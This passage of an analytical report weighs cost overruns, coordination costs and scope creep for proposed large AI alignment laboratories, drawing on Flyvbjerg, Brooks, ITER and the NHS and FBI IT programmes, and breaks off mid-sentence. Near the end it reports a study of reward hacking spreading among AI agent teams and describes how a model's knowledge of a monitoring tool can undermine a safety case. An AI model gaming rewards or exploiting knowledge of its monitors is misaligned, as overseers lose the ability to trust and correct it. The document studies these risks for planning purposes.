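Two researchers on construction costs, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, attacked Flyvbjerg's work in 2018, calling some of it "fake news". They argued that measuring overruns from the decision to build inflates them, and that the original 258 projects were not representative of transport projects in general. They dismissed the statistic about nine projects in ten as a "factoid", and cited smaller overruns in studies of American highways and Australian infrastructure.

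Flyvbjerg and colleagues have the better argument about which baseline to use when deciding whether to fund a project, because the approved budget is the figure the decision-maker sees. They also show that the rival studies are poor comparisons. The highway projects cost only a few million dollars each, and the Australian study assumed that projects without early cost data had no early overruns. In Love's earlier sample of 58 Australian projects, 55 went over budget, even though he measured from the contract date, which comes after budget approval.

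The complaint about the sample is harder to dismiss. Flyvbjerg's team conceded in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative, but argued that the true record must be worse, because managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their figures. This is plausible, but critics cannot test it. The database is closed to outsiders, partly because many companies and agencies shared their data in confidence. The team's reply that its results are statistically significant does not answer the complaint, since a biased sample can produce very significant results.

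Välilä (2024), a more recent critic, accepts the numbers but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* points out that the data measure how far projects missed their forecasts, not whether they were worth building. In a sample of 1,603 projects, average costs were 43 percent above forecast and first-year use was 17 percent below it. At these averages, a project forecast to cost 100 and bring benefits of 20 a year would cost 143 and bring 16.6 a year. Over 25 years, discounted at 4 percent a year, those benefits are worth about 259, so the project would still be a good investment. If the forecast benefits were only 10 a year, it would make a small loss.

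Välilä ran 1,000 simulations of the average project, with first-year benefits ranging from 10 to 50 percent of the forecast cost, and 87.5 percent of them showed a net benefit. This result depends heavily on that range, and he acknowledges that large infrastructure projects may fall below it. He also left out running costs. The simulations still show that a large overrun is weak evidence that a project was a mistake, but given these limits, they do not show that the projects were worthwhile.

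The economist Albert Hirschman went further in 1967 and argued that underestimating costs can be useful. People underestimate the difficulties of a large project, he wrote, but they also underestimate their ability to solve problems, so they would never start if they saw the difficulties in advance. Under what he called the "Hiding Hand", builders discover the difficulties only when it is too late to turn back, and then find solutions. The historian John Sawyer had made a similar case in 1952 about early canals and railways, whose builders had underestimated demand as badly as cost. Malcolm Gladwell revived the idea for a popular audience in 2013.

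Flyvbjerg objects that Hirschman relied on 11 projects and told a colleague that he had deliberately emphasised unexpected successes. Sawyer had likewise left out the failures. If planners are optimists, we should expect them to overestimate benefits as well as underestimate costs, and the two errors compound each other. A larger dataset supports Flyvbjerg. He and Dirk Bester found that benefits fell short on average in every category of project, and that the types with large cost overruns also tended to have large benefit shortfalls (Conversable Economist, *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits*, 2021). Flyvbjerg adds that deceiving a legislature is wrong even in a good cause, and that a project funded on a false estimate may displace a better one.

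The Hiding Hand is somewhat more likely to operate in research. The number of passengers limits a railway's benefits, but nothing comparable limits the value of a discovery, and planners cannot forecast what researchers will find. But well-known examples of expensive research with unexpected benefits have the same defect as Hirschman's examples, because people remember the discoveries and forget the projects that led nowhere.

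### A telescope and an unfinished accelerator

People who think overruns matter little can point to the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA expected it to take 12 years, and it took 19. In *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner put its final cost at $8.8 billion, 450 percent over budget, which implies an original budget of about $1.6 billion. Yet the telescope is a scientific success. It works almost a million miles from Earth and has allowed astronomers to study some of the earliest galaxies.

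The telescope did what it was built to do, so it does not support the pessimist's first premise, that large projects fail at their purpose. Its success does not show that NASA spent the money well, because the extra 7 billion dollars might have paid for several smaller missions, whose discoveries nobody can now compare with the telescope's.

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in a ring-shaped tunnel under Texas. Its estimated cost rose repeatedly, and Congress cancelled it in 1993, after contractors had dug part of the tunnel. The incentives that the Cato Institute describes were evidently not strong enough to save it, although Texas stood to gain a great deal from the spending.

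The collider's cost overrun cannot be calculated, because nobody knows what it would have cost to finish. Datasets that include only completed projects, such as the one in the 2022 study of IT projects, would exclude it. Statistics on overruns therefore miss the cases in which rising costs do the most harm.

The collider also shows why the cost of an alignment project should be considered together with its chance of success. Sponsors do not always pay two or three times the budget, even when success would be worth that much. Each large overrun gives opponents another opportunity to end the project, so a higher cost can lower the chance of any result.

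Cancelling an alignment project would waste less than cancelling a particle accelerator, which is useless to physicists until its ring is complete. An unfinished research programme still leaves behind papers, tests and trained people, and half of the planned processors can still run experiments. The loss would be greatest if the project had staked everything on a single training run or method and funding ended before it was finished.

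### Forecasting from similar projects

Flyvbjerg's remedy for poor estimates is reference-class forecasting, which replaces a planner's judgement of one project with the record of many. It has three steps:

1. Choose a group of completed projects that resemble the new one.
2. List their overruns in order of size.
3. Decide what risk of going over budget is acceptable, and add the corresponding percentage to the estimate.

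Suppose half of the projects in the class exceeded their cost estimates by more than 40 percent, and a fifth by more than 100 percent. A government willing to accept an even chance of going over budget would add 40 percent to a 10 billion dollar estimate and set aside 14 billion. One willing to accept only a one in five chance would set aside 20 billion.

The method depends on finding enough similar projects. *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes*, prepared for the National Infrastructure Commission, a British advisory body, bases its schedule forecast for the first nuclear plant of a given design on only five earlier cases. With so few, one unusual plant can change the forecast a great deal. A wider class would contain more cases, but they would be less similar.

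Planners often say their project is unique. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) links this habit to forecasting accuracy and performance in real investments, and Budzier now calls the phrase "this project is unique" the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout. Supporters of an alignment project are especially likely to say it. They would be right about the research, but much of the money would go on buildings, electrical equipment and software, which are not unique.

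No single class fits an entire alignment project. Construction is the right comparison for its data centres, but IT is a better one for the software that ties together thousands of processors and for the secure platforms through which researchers would use other people's models, since these have many interdependent parts. The 2025 comparison of project types also mentions ambiguous goals as a possible cause of extreme IT overruns, which it could neither confirm nor rule out. An alignment project's goals would be more ambiguous than those of a payroll system.

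Basic research most closely matches the project's purpose, but it is the least useful comparison for forecasting cost. The telescope and the collider were scientific instruments, so their costs were engineering costs. Scientists with a five-year grant normally spend it and then stop or apply for more. They may discover nothing, but they cannot spend five times the grant. A sponsor should therefore ask how often similar research programmes have produced a usable method, though no database of overruns contains the answer.

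### Which costs could run away

Among the main proposals, only the European laboratory has an itemised budget, which makes it possible to see where an overrun might come from. Juijn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it would cost 31.5 billion euros, including 6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power systems. Flyvbjerg describes overruns of 50 percent as common in major infrastructure, and an overrun of that size on these items would add about 3.3 billion euros, or a tenth of the whole budget. Even if they overran as badly as the average nuclear power plant, they would add 7.8 billion, a quarter of the total, which would be embarrassing but would not ruin the project.

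Costs should escalate less for data centres than for nuclear plants, because data centres repeat the same halls and racks, and the first hall can operate while builders finish the next. The exceptions are the connection to the electricity grid, which the laboratory cannot build by itself, and any special security. A sealed facility for dangerous models, like the one in Hammond's plan, would have more custom parts and fewer precedents than a commercial data centre.

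The processors and the equipment that connects them are a much larger item, at 18 billion euros. The main risk is the price of the processors, which the estimate puts at about 65,000 euros each for 200,000. If that price rose by half, the laboratory could pay another 6.5 billion euros, or stay within its budget and buy about 133,000. A sponsor can therefore cap this cost if it accepts less computing power. The makers of the James Webb telescope had no such option, because two thirds of its parts would not have made a working telescope.

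Staff are the easiest cost to control in any one year. The managers of the European laboratory could decide not to hire the last few hundred of its 3,000 people. Costs could still escalate if the work takes longer than planned. Salaries, energy and other running costs come to about 2.3 billion euros a year, so each extra year would add roughly 7 percent to the original budget. That is somewhat worse than in large construction projects, where Flyvbjerg found that each extra year was associated with an additional overrun of 4.6 percentage points. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so there is no upper limit on the cost of a promise to pay the staff until they solve it.

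Computing time poses the greatest risk of cost escalation if the project promises to keep up with the leading companies, as the European laboratory was meant to. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced 100 billion dollars for American data centres, the first part of a plan to spend 500 billion over four years. That total is about fifteen times the cost of the European laboratory and half the cost of the trillion-dollar training run that MacAskill expects if trends continue. If a laboratory had to match such spending, its competitors would set its budget, and its sponsors could not use any reference class of finished projects to predict how high it would go.

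MacAskill's joint AGI project has this problem in its most severe form, because its members would have to outspend every company. The safety laboratory that Ho and colleagues describe could largely avoid it by studying models that companies had already paid to train, and its sponsors could fix the computing budget each year, as they do for a university. If that budget turned out to be too small, the laboratory would stay within it by running fewer experiments, on older or smaller models, and auditors would find no overrun.

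## Coordination costs

Coordination cost is the time and money that people and organisations spend on staying consistent with one another rather than on the work itself. It rises with the number of people, and rises further when they answer to different institutions or governments. A laboratory can stay within its budget and still produce little if its staff spend most of their time keeping one another informed. How much coordination costs would hurt a central alignment project depends on whether researchers can split alignment into parts and work on them separately.

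### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on it, including programmers, writers, clerks and managers. Brooks estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) explains why large software projects run late and why adding people to a late project makes matters worse.

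Managers plan in person-months, which treats people and time as interchangeable. Ten people for one month do cost as much as one person for ten months, but Brooks argued that they make the same progress only when workers can divide the task and never need to talk, as in picking cotton. On most projects, newcomers have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and experienced colleagues have to stop work to teach them. People whose parts must fit together also have to talk. Some tasks, including much of debugging, have to happen in a fixed order, so adding people doesn't shorten them.

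Brooks gives an example in which three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it in. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team does only two person-months of work that month and has seven left. Five people could do that in another 1.4 months. The job would take 4.4 months in total, which is late but sooner than the five months the original three would have needed.

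Brooks reaches a more pessimistic result by also counting the time spent redividing the work among five people and doing the extra testing this requires. The newcomers make no difference if these tasks take three person-months. They delay the project if the tasks take more, in which case Brooks's law holds: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks called his law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, an outrageous oversimplification. It applies only when the project is already late, because people who join at the start have time to make up for the effort spent training them. The parts of the work must also depend on one another, so the law does not apply to a funder who pays a hundred new groups to study separate questions.

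Brooks also thought that a small team would be too slow to build a very large system. He imagined ten programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and assumed that easier communication would make them seven times as productive again. They would still have needed about ten years to write OS/360 (5,000 person-years ÷ (10 × 7 × 7) ≈ 10), and by then it might have been obsolete. A small alignment group, however good, may likewise be too slow to produce the methods its sponsor wants before companies deploy the systems that need them.

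### Counting the links

In a group of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2.

Three people form three pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500. If each pair needed two minutes a week to coordinate, each person in the larger group would spend 33 hours a week on it.

No organisation works like this. Very large scientific groups often consist of many smaller teams, according to the National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015). If the 1,000 people are divided into 100 teams of ten, and the team leaders all talk to one another, there are 4,500 pairs within teams (45 in each) and 4,950 pairs of leaders. The total is 9,450, less than 2 percent of the original number. At two minutes a pair, an ordinary member spends 18 minutes a week on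 coordination and a leader spends about three and a half hours.

Brooks favoured a version of this in which each team of ten has one lead programmer who makes all the design decisions, and the others support that person. A project of 200 people would then have to coordinate only the 20 leads. His evidence that such teams work was a single small trial.

The saving is real only if the teams' tasks are separable. The new arrangement cuts the direct link between 490,050 pairs of people, some of whom may need it. A question from a member of one team to a member of another now passes through both teams' leaders. If each of the 900 ordinary members needs one answer a week from another team, each leader handles 18 questions a week. If each member needs ten, each leader handles 180 and has little time for other work.

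When asking is slow, people guess, and nobody discovers the wrong guesses until the parts are put together. Brooks set aside half of a software schedule for testing. He found that projects that allowed less often seemed on time until the final tests, when they were fully staffed and a delay cost the most.

### Collaborations between universities

Unlike programmers, researchers often disagree about what they are building. In 2005, the management scholars Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler published a study of coordination costs in 62 research collaborations that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999 (abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*). Projects with lead researchers at more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Projects that spanned more disciplines did as well as the rest. Meeting in person slightly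 helped teams spread across universities.

*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined a larger sample of 491 projects with the same funder and counted outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects with more universities again tended to have fewer outcomes. They also tended to do less of the coordination that seemed to help, especially dividing responsibilities clearly and passing on knowledge. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, this lack of coordination explained the shortfall.

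Neither study can establish that adding universities caused the worse results. Nobody assigned projects to universities at random, and researchers may recruit distant partners because a problem is unusually hard. Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, classed both of his own studies as weak causal evidence and found no published study of science teams that provided strong causal evidence.

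A third study, *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues, 2013), has a better design because it compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began and five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less when the group drew on more institutions or, contrary to the 2005 finding, more disciplines. A central laboratory that hired its researchers and put them in one building would avoid the institutional part of this problem, which counts in favour of centralization.

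Cummings also asks whether a funder with $1.5 million should support one team of 15 or three teams of five. The large team has 105 pairs of members to coordinate, while the small teams have 30 in total. He expects the large team to publish more if its members can work fairly independently, and the small teams to publish more if everyone's work has to fit together. His review only covers teams of up to about 15, so applying it to a laboratory of 3,000 is a large extrapolation. Managers can also make coordination easier. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) identifies measures that support teamwork, including changes to how teams choose members and how leaders run the teams.

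### Team size and original work

A large team might produce more papers but fewer new ideas. Wu, Wang and Evans tested this on more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017). The version they published in *Nature* in 2019 used a sample of 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), and the result became one of the most cited about scientific teams.

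They measured whether later researchers treated a paper as a replacement for earlier work or as an addition to it. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*).

The disruption score runs from −1, for a paper that everyone cites alongside its sources, to 1, for a paper that everyone cites without them. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. People working alone were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, and 72 percent more likely to write a highly disruptive one.

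Part of this effect reflects the kind of work that large teams do. When Wu and colleagues compared the same authors in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter, nearly two thirds of the effect remained. This rules out the explanation that original people simply prefer to work alone, but a scientist might still take strange ideas to one colleague and routine ones to a consortium. The data also omit every team that published nothing, a limitation that Cummings says applies to all studies based on lists of authors.

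The result held in about 90 percent of disciplines, but not consistently in engineering and computing, the fields closest to alignment. Researchers in those fields publish mainly in conference proceedings, which the dataset left out. Small grants may not help, because small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), the sociologists Huang and Xie challenge the central finding. They point out that large teams cite more references. Later papers are more likely to cite something on a longer reference list, which lowers the original paper's disruption index regardless of what it contributed. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until the lists were of similar length across team sizes, disruption rose with team size. It also rose under their own new index, which compares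 a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They examined 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the original index classifies as developing earlier work, and found that the new index classifies 106 of them as disruptive. One of the 106 reported making a larger sample of an exotic state of matter that another group had created shortly before. The new index plainly has a defect, but Huang and Xie had also reversed the result with the original index, so the defect is not enough to refute their case.

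Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams were still more likely to produce strongly developmental work. This supports the 2019 claim about large teams, but the reply did not retest whether small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers, which is what matters to a sponsor worried about originality. Until someone settles that question, the 2019 finding is a poor reason to reject a large alignment project. Also, a "team" in these studies is the list of authors on one paper, and an institution of 3,000 people can publish papers by groups of three.

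### Seven governments and one reactor

Governments add a further difficulty because each wants some of the work for its own industry. The fusion experiment ITER, under construction in southern France, has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the others 9.1 percent each, according to ITER. They pay about nine tenths of this by delivering finished components, systems or buildings instead of cash. ITER acknowledges that dividing the manufacturing makes the project more complex. But some of the extra cost buys something the members want, since ITER says the arrangement also strengthens each member's fusion industry.

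ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, has nine wedge-shaped sectors of 440 tonnes each. Manufacturers have to build each sector to within a few millimetres of the design so that the equipment inside will fit. Europe was originally going to make seven sectors and South Korea two, but in 2016 the partners moved two of Europe's to South Korea. South Korea delivered its last sector in November 2024. Europe's last arrived in autumn 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began, as World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports.

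In 2022 ITER announced that sectors already on the site deviated from the design along the edges where they had to be welded together, and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. Repairs delayed assembly. A single company can also make misshapen parts, but at ITER the organisation assembling the parts had not bought them and could not simply change supplier.

ITER's leaders have tried to centralise decisions. Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, set up a reserve fund for design changes and a board on which the central organisation and the members' agencies made decisions jointly. His successor, Pietro Barabaschi, spoke in 2024 of "reorganising massively" for efficiency (Science|Business, *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*). Assembly has since gone better, and workers installed the sixth of the nine sector modules in July 2026, almost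 six months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026).

ITER was originally due to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2018. In 2016 its council moved the date to 2025. The current plan, described in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, is to start operation in 2034, reach full plasma current in 2036, and use the fuel mixture intended for power stations in 2039. The machine will be more complete in 2034 than it would have been in 2025, so useful research is delayed by somewhat less than nine years.

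The members' timetables do not fully match the central one. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* projects that the United States will finish its hardware in December 2035, after operation is due to begin. Congress also decides each year how much to spend, and the project's director-general in France cannot make it act faster.

Nobody can say exactly what ITER costs. Barabaschi put the cost of the latest delay at 5 billion euros but would not give a total for the project, because contributions in kind make it hard to calculate. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* describes an earlier ITER Organization estimate of 18 to 22 billion euros up to first plasma. Scaling up the American estimate for the American share gave 44 billion, which the organisation called "highly inaccurate", partly because American contracts cost more. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore,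 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at 25.8 billion euros, up by 4.2 billion. That exceeds the ITER Organization's earlier estimate for the whole machine, but the figures may use different prices and cover different periods, so the difference cannot be treated as a cost overrun.

Coordination explains only part of ITER's delays and cost overruns. Nobody has built a reactor like it before, and a single government might also have finished it late. The Superconducting Super Collider's estimated cost kept rising with the American government in charge. ITER is better evidence for the narrower point that when partners contribute components instead of money, the central organization loses control of the schedule and the cost, and even loses track of how much the project costs.

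An AI project could avoid most of this by asking its members for cash and using it to buy standard processors, which few countries could insist on making themselves. The members would still compete over where the data centres went and who got the research money. The European plan would send much of the research to partner institutions, and projects scattered in this way did worst in Cummings and Kiesler's studies. MacAskill's plan to hire companies as contractors should make the engineering easier to coordinate, but nine governments would still have to agree on what the system should aim at.

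### Which alignment work divides well

Of all alignment work, evaluations come closest to being divisible among teams that don't need to communicate. One team can test whether a model deceives its users while another tests whether it interferes with its own monitoring, and neither has to wait for the other. The teams do need a common format for results and access to the same version of the model. They should also share findings occasionally, because a model that has learned to recognise one team's tests may recognise the other's.

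Interpretability work is also easy to divide among groups if they can work on a shared model. Researchers can study different behaviours, or the same behaviour with different tools, and learn of each other's results through publication. Two groups will sometimes make the same discovery, which wastes some money, but independent repetition is useful in a field where results are hard to check.

The case for a central body is strongest for computing services. If 100 research groups each had to arrange access to models and processors with every other group, they would need 4,950 agreements, compared with 100 if one organisation supplied them all. The supplier would have to manage the queue, and its platform would be a large piece of interdependent software, subject to all the problems Brooks described. But the researchers who used it would not need to coordinate with one another.

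The parts of a training method interact, and so do the parts of a safety case. Suppose one team shows that a monitoring tool catches a model's harmful actions, assuming the model doesn't know how the tool works. Another team then improves the model by training it on technical documents, some of which describe the tool. Both teams have done good work, but the safety argument no longer holds because the model may now know how the tool works. A safety case that rests on 30 such results has 435 pairs that might conflict, and no team is responsible for looking for conflicts unless someone assigns that job.

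To limit coordination costs in software, Brooks proposed that a very small group design the whole system and let others decide how to build each part. He saw this work on IBM's System/360 computers and saw OS/360 go badly without it. An alignment project could do much the same, with perhaps ten people responsible for the overall argument and several hundred testing its premises. Those ten would need the authority to reject good research that did not fit. They would also need to be right about the overall approach, which is much harder in alignment than in operating system design.

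Coordinating the European laboratory's research programmes should be easy, since even ten directors would form only 45 pairs. But if most of the laboratory's 3,000 staff worked in these programmes, each programme would have several hundred people. A director who let a programme of that size grow around one tightly connected design would run into the same coordination problems as OS/360.

### Secrecy and clearances

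Ho and colleagues suggest compartments for research on the newest models, and Hammond's plan would put the most dangerous experiments in sealed facilities. Secrecy reduces the number of links, but it may cut links that researchers need, because security officers choose which to cut by how sensitive the information is. If each of the 100 team leaders could talk to only ten other leaders, the project would have 5,000 pairs instead of 9,450. In the example of the monitoring tool, keeping its design secret from the training team would also make the conflict harder to notice.

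Clearances add to the first of Brooks's costs, the time before a newcomer is useful. If vetting took six months and the European laboratory put all 3,000 staff through it, they would spend 1,500 person-years waiting. At the plan's average of 500,000 euros per person a year, paying them to wait would cost 750 million euros. The true cost would be lower, because most could do unclassified work in the meantime. More of it would come from foreign researchers, who are harder to vet and on whom an international project would depend.

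A project can limit the damage by classifying little of its work. Researchers can do most work on evaluations and older models in the open, and the project could require clearances only for people who handle the weights of the newest models or study methods of attack. The group responsible for the overall argument would need clearance for everything, which is another reason to keep it small.

### AI workers

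Brooks's coordination costs come from employing people, but AI agents now do much of the work that programmers did in the 1960s. Using agents greatly reduces the time and effort spent training new workers, because a manager can start 1,000 copies of an agent with the same instructions and documents in minutes, although each copy will lack whatever nobody wrote down. Communication becomes faster but still takes computation. If each of the 1,000 agents reads a one-page report from each of the others, they process 999,000 pages in total.

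Some of the work also still has to be done in order. Brooks's rule of thumb for a software schedule was one third planning, one sixth coding and one half testing. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, a 12-month project would still take ten months. AI agents now help with planning and testing too, so the real gain can be larger, but it depends on the slowest remaining steps.

Google DeepMind's experience fits this. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Unless that share falls, a laboratory that uses agents to produce ten times as many changes will need people to steer or contribute to ten times as many. However, The News International's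 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Something like Brooks's conditions also seems to apply to groups of AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and structure. On financial analysis, which agents can divide among themselves, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Newer models may coordinate better, but they would still have to take such steps in order.

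Cheating can also spread among AI agents, a problem Brooks did not have to consider. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

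Each link between agents can therefore pass on bad conduct as well as useful results. This is a particular problem in alignment research, where a false result may look as good as a true one and few people can tell them apart. A project could isolate its agents and have people carry findings between them, which would slow the spread of cheating but lose much of the speed that was a reason to use agents. The loss of speed would be small for evaluations, which agents can do separately anyway, and largest for training methods and safety cases, where agents would most need to see one another's work.

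## Scope creep

Scope creep is growth or change in what a project must deliver without a matching decision about money, time or purpose. It can lead even a well-coordinated project to produce the wrong thing. But a laboratory that discovers after two years that its main method cannot work should drop it, and a useful definition of scope creep would not count that as a failure. We can tell scope creep from learning by asking who decided on the change, on what evidence, and what they did about the budget and deadline.

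Suppose an alignment laboratory has 100 million dollars and four years to develop ways of monitoring AI agents. If its researchers find that agents behave differently in groups, and the board adds experiments on groups along with 30 million dollars and another year, the laboratory is acting on something it has learned. It would be scope creep if a ministry asked for a tool to detect tax fraud and the director agreed, to keep the ministry friendly, without asking for more staff or time. Many real changes fall between the two, for instance when managers have good evidence for a change but leave the budget alone.

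Auditors documented all these kinds of changes in two large public IT programmes. IT projects are more prone than others to extreme overruns, so these cases are worse than typical.

### England's National Programme for IT

In June 2002 the British government launched the National Programme for IT, which was supposed to give every patient in England's National Health Service (NHS) an electronic record. Prime Minister Tony Blair wanted it finished in two years. *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (Campion-Awwad, Hayton and colleagues, 2014) reports that the official in charge, Sir John Pattison, "swallowed hard" and accepted two years and nine months. *England's national programme for IT* (Greenhalgh and Keen, 2013) notes that policy documents predicted staff would be working almost without paper by then.

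The published plan combined national standards with local control, which appealed to many health professionals. The most popular suggestion was to sign about 28 medium-sized contracts, one for each regional health authority. Officials instead grouped the authorities into five regions and gave four large companies contracts worth about £5 billion to supply records systems across them. According to Campion-Awwad and colleagues, Pattison thought the programme was too large for hospitals to choose their own suppliers from an approved list. He held this view before the arrival of Richard Granger, who ran the purchasing and usually gets the blame.

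Senior officials made this decision with little evidence for it. A government review in July 2002 had found support for central management as long as it came with local control, and warned that the programme was not ready to start buying. The draft specification drew more than 190 responses, and the health department later recognised that it had allowed too little time for consultation. Officials kept the 2010 completion date for the whole system. Nobody ever wrote a business case for the programme as a whole, so there was no document to judge the change against.

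The central contracts looked like a success at first. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006) praised the speed of the purchasing and cited an estimate, commissioned by the programme's own agency, that buying centrally had saved £4.5 billion. Suppliers would be paid only for systems that worked. The auditors put total spending at £12.4 billion over ten years, in 2004-05 prices. That figure includes local spending, central management and other items outside the £6.2 billion of main contracts, so the difference between the two figures does not show that the cost had doubled.

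One addition to the programme went fairly well. By 2006 its managers had approved and budgeted for £382 million of contracted projects beyond the original scope, mostly a system for storing and sharing X-rays. In its 2011 audit, *The National Programme for IT in the NHS*, the National Audit Office counted the X-ray system among the national systems that were almost complete and mostly valuable to the NHS.

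Patient records went much worse. The suppliers had to adapt their systems to individual hospitals far more than planned. Fujitsu, the supplier for the south of England, wanted extra money for what it called new requirements. The health department replied that most of these were repairs to make the system fit for purpose. The department terminated the contract in 2008, and its legal costs had reached £31.5 million by 2013. Both sides may have been sincere. The contracts specified the results the department wanted and left the technical means to the supplier, so there was no agreed scope to settle whether a feature was new or had been missing all along.

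The people who would use the systems had little say in them. The programme's agency did most of its buying before it tried to win over NHS staff, partly because it did not want to raise expectations it might not meet. Many family doctors feared losing computer systems they liked. This resistance later cost the department money. The department had promised one supplier, CSC, that 160 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) would be available to take CSC's records system, but could not keep that promise. UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013) reports that this weakened the department's position when it tried to renegotiate, even though CSC had performed poorly. By then the department assumed that only 22 trusts would take the system.

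In 2009 the department began to let hospitals build on the systems they already had. This change looks more like learning, because the department had years of failed installations as evidence. In London it also dropped all 1,243 family doctors' practices from the contract and cut the number of hospital trusts from 32 to 15. But according to the National Audit Office, this saved only £73 million out of £1,021 million, because the department was also paying more to tailor the systems. London was getting far less than it had ordered for 93 percent of the price, whereas people usually think of scope creep as growth.

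The programme had spent about £6.4 billion, in 2004-05 prices, by March 2011. That September the government announced that it would dismantle the programme, although its parts continued under separate managers. The department estimated benefits of £3.7 billion up to March 2012, about half of what it had spent by then. It expected the systems to produce lifetime benefits of £10.7 billion and cost £9.8 billion, but the National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement for programmes previously managed* considered this forecast very uncertain, and the cost figure left out some large future bills. *Translating Health IT Policy into Practice in the UK National Health Service* (Currie, 2014) followed the programme for a decade and found that continuous policy changes had disrupted it throughout.

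### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The FBI had a much better reason to change its plans. In mid-2001 it began Trilogy, a three-year, $379.8 million programme to modernise its computers. One part, budgeted at $119.2 million, would put a web interface on the bureau's obsolete system for managing investigations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI concluded that the web interface would not let agents share information well enough to prevent terrorism, so it decided to build a new system instead, the Virtual Case File, which would replace paper files altogether.

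The evidence for this change was strong, and finishing the original design would have been foolish. But the FBI shortened the schedule as the task grew. It wanted the new system in December 2003, six months before the simpler one was originally due. Congress provided $78 million to speed up Trilogy, and further additions took the total to $581.1 million, 53 percent more than first planned, without adjusting for inflation.

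More money did not help, because the FBI had never decided exactly what it was buying. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) quotes one project manager's estimate that Trilogy's scope grew by about 80 percent. The contract paid the supplier's costs and had no firm milestones or penalties. Fifteen important IT managers came and went in about three years, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. The first version arrived on time, but the FBI rejected it because it did not work properly. Outside engineers found 37 basic design flaws. For example, one server's backup sat directly beneath it, so a can of soda spilled on the server would destroy both.

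The FBI abandoned the Virtual Case File in March 2005, after committing $170 million to it. The inspector general acknowledged that outside events had forced some of the changes to the project, but thought firm requirements and deadlines would have limited the damage. The inspector general recommended freezing the critical requirements before the FBI signed another contract.

### How the FBI rescued Sentinel

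The successor, Sentinel, began in March 2006 with a budget of $425 million and a completion date of December 2009. Lockheed Martin was to build it in four phases. By August 2010 the FBI had spent about $405 million of a budget that had risen to $451 million, and two phases remained. Mitre, a research organisation that advises the government, estimated that finishing would take another six years and $351 million.

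The FBI then took over the work itself. It cut Lockheed Martin's staff on the project from about 135 to about 10, and organised development into cycles of two weeks, each of which was supposed to end with tested, working software. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel Project* (2011) shows how this made progress easier to measure. The team had given each piece of work a number of points according to its size. By late August 2011 it had 1,548 points left and was completing about 80 per cycle, so it needed

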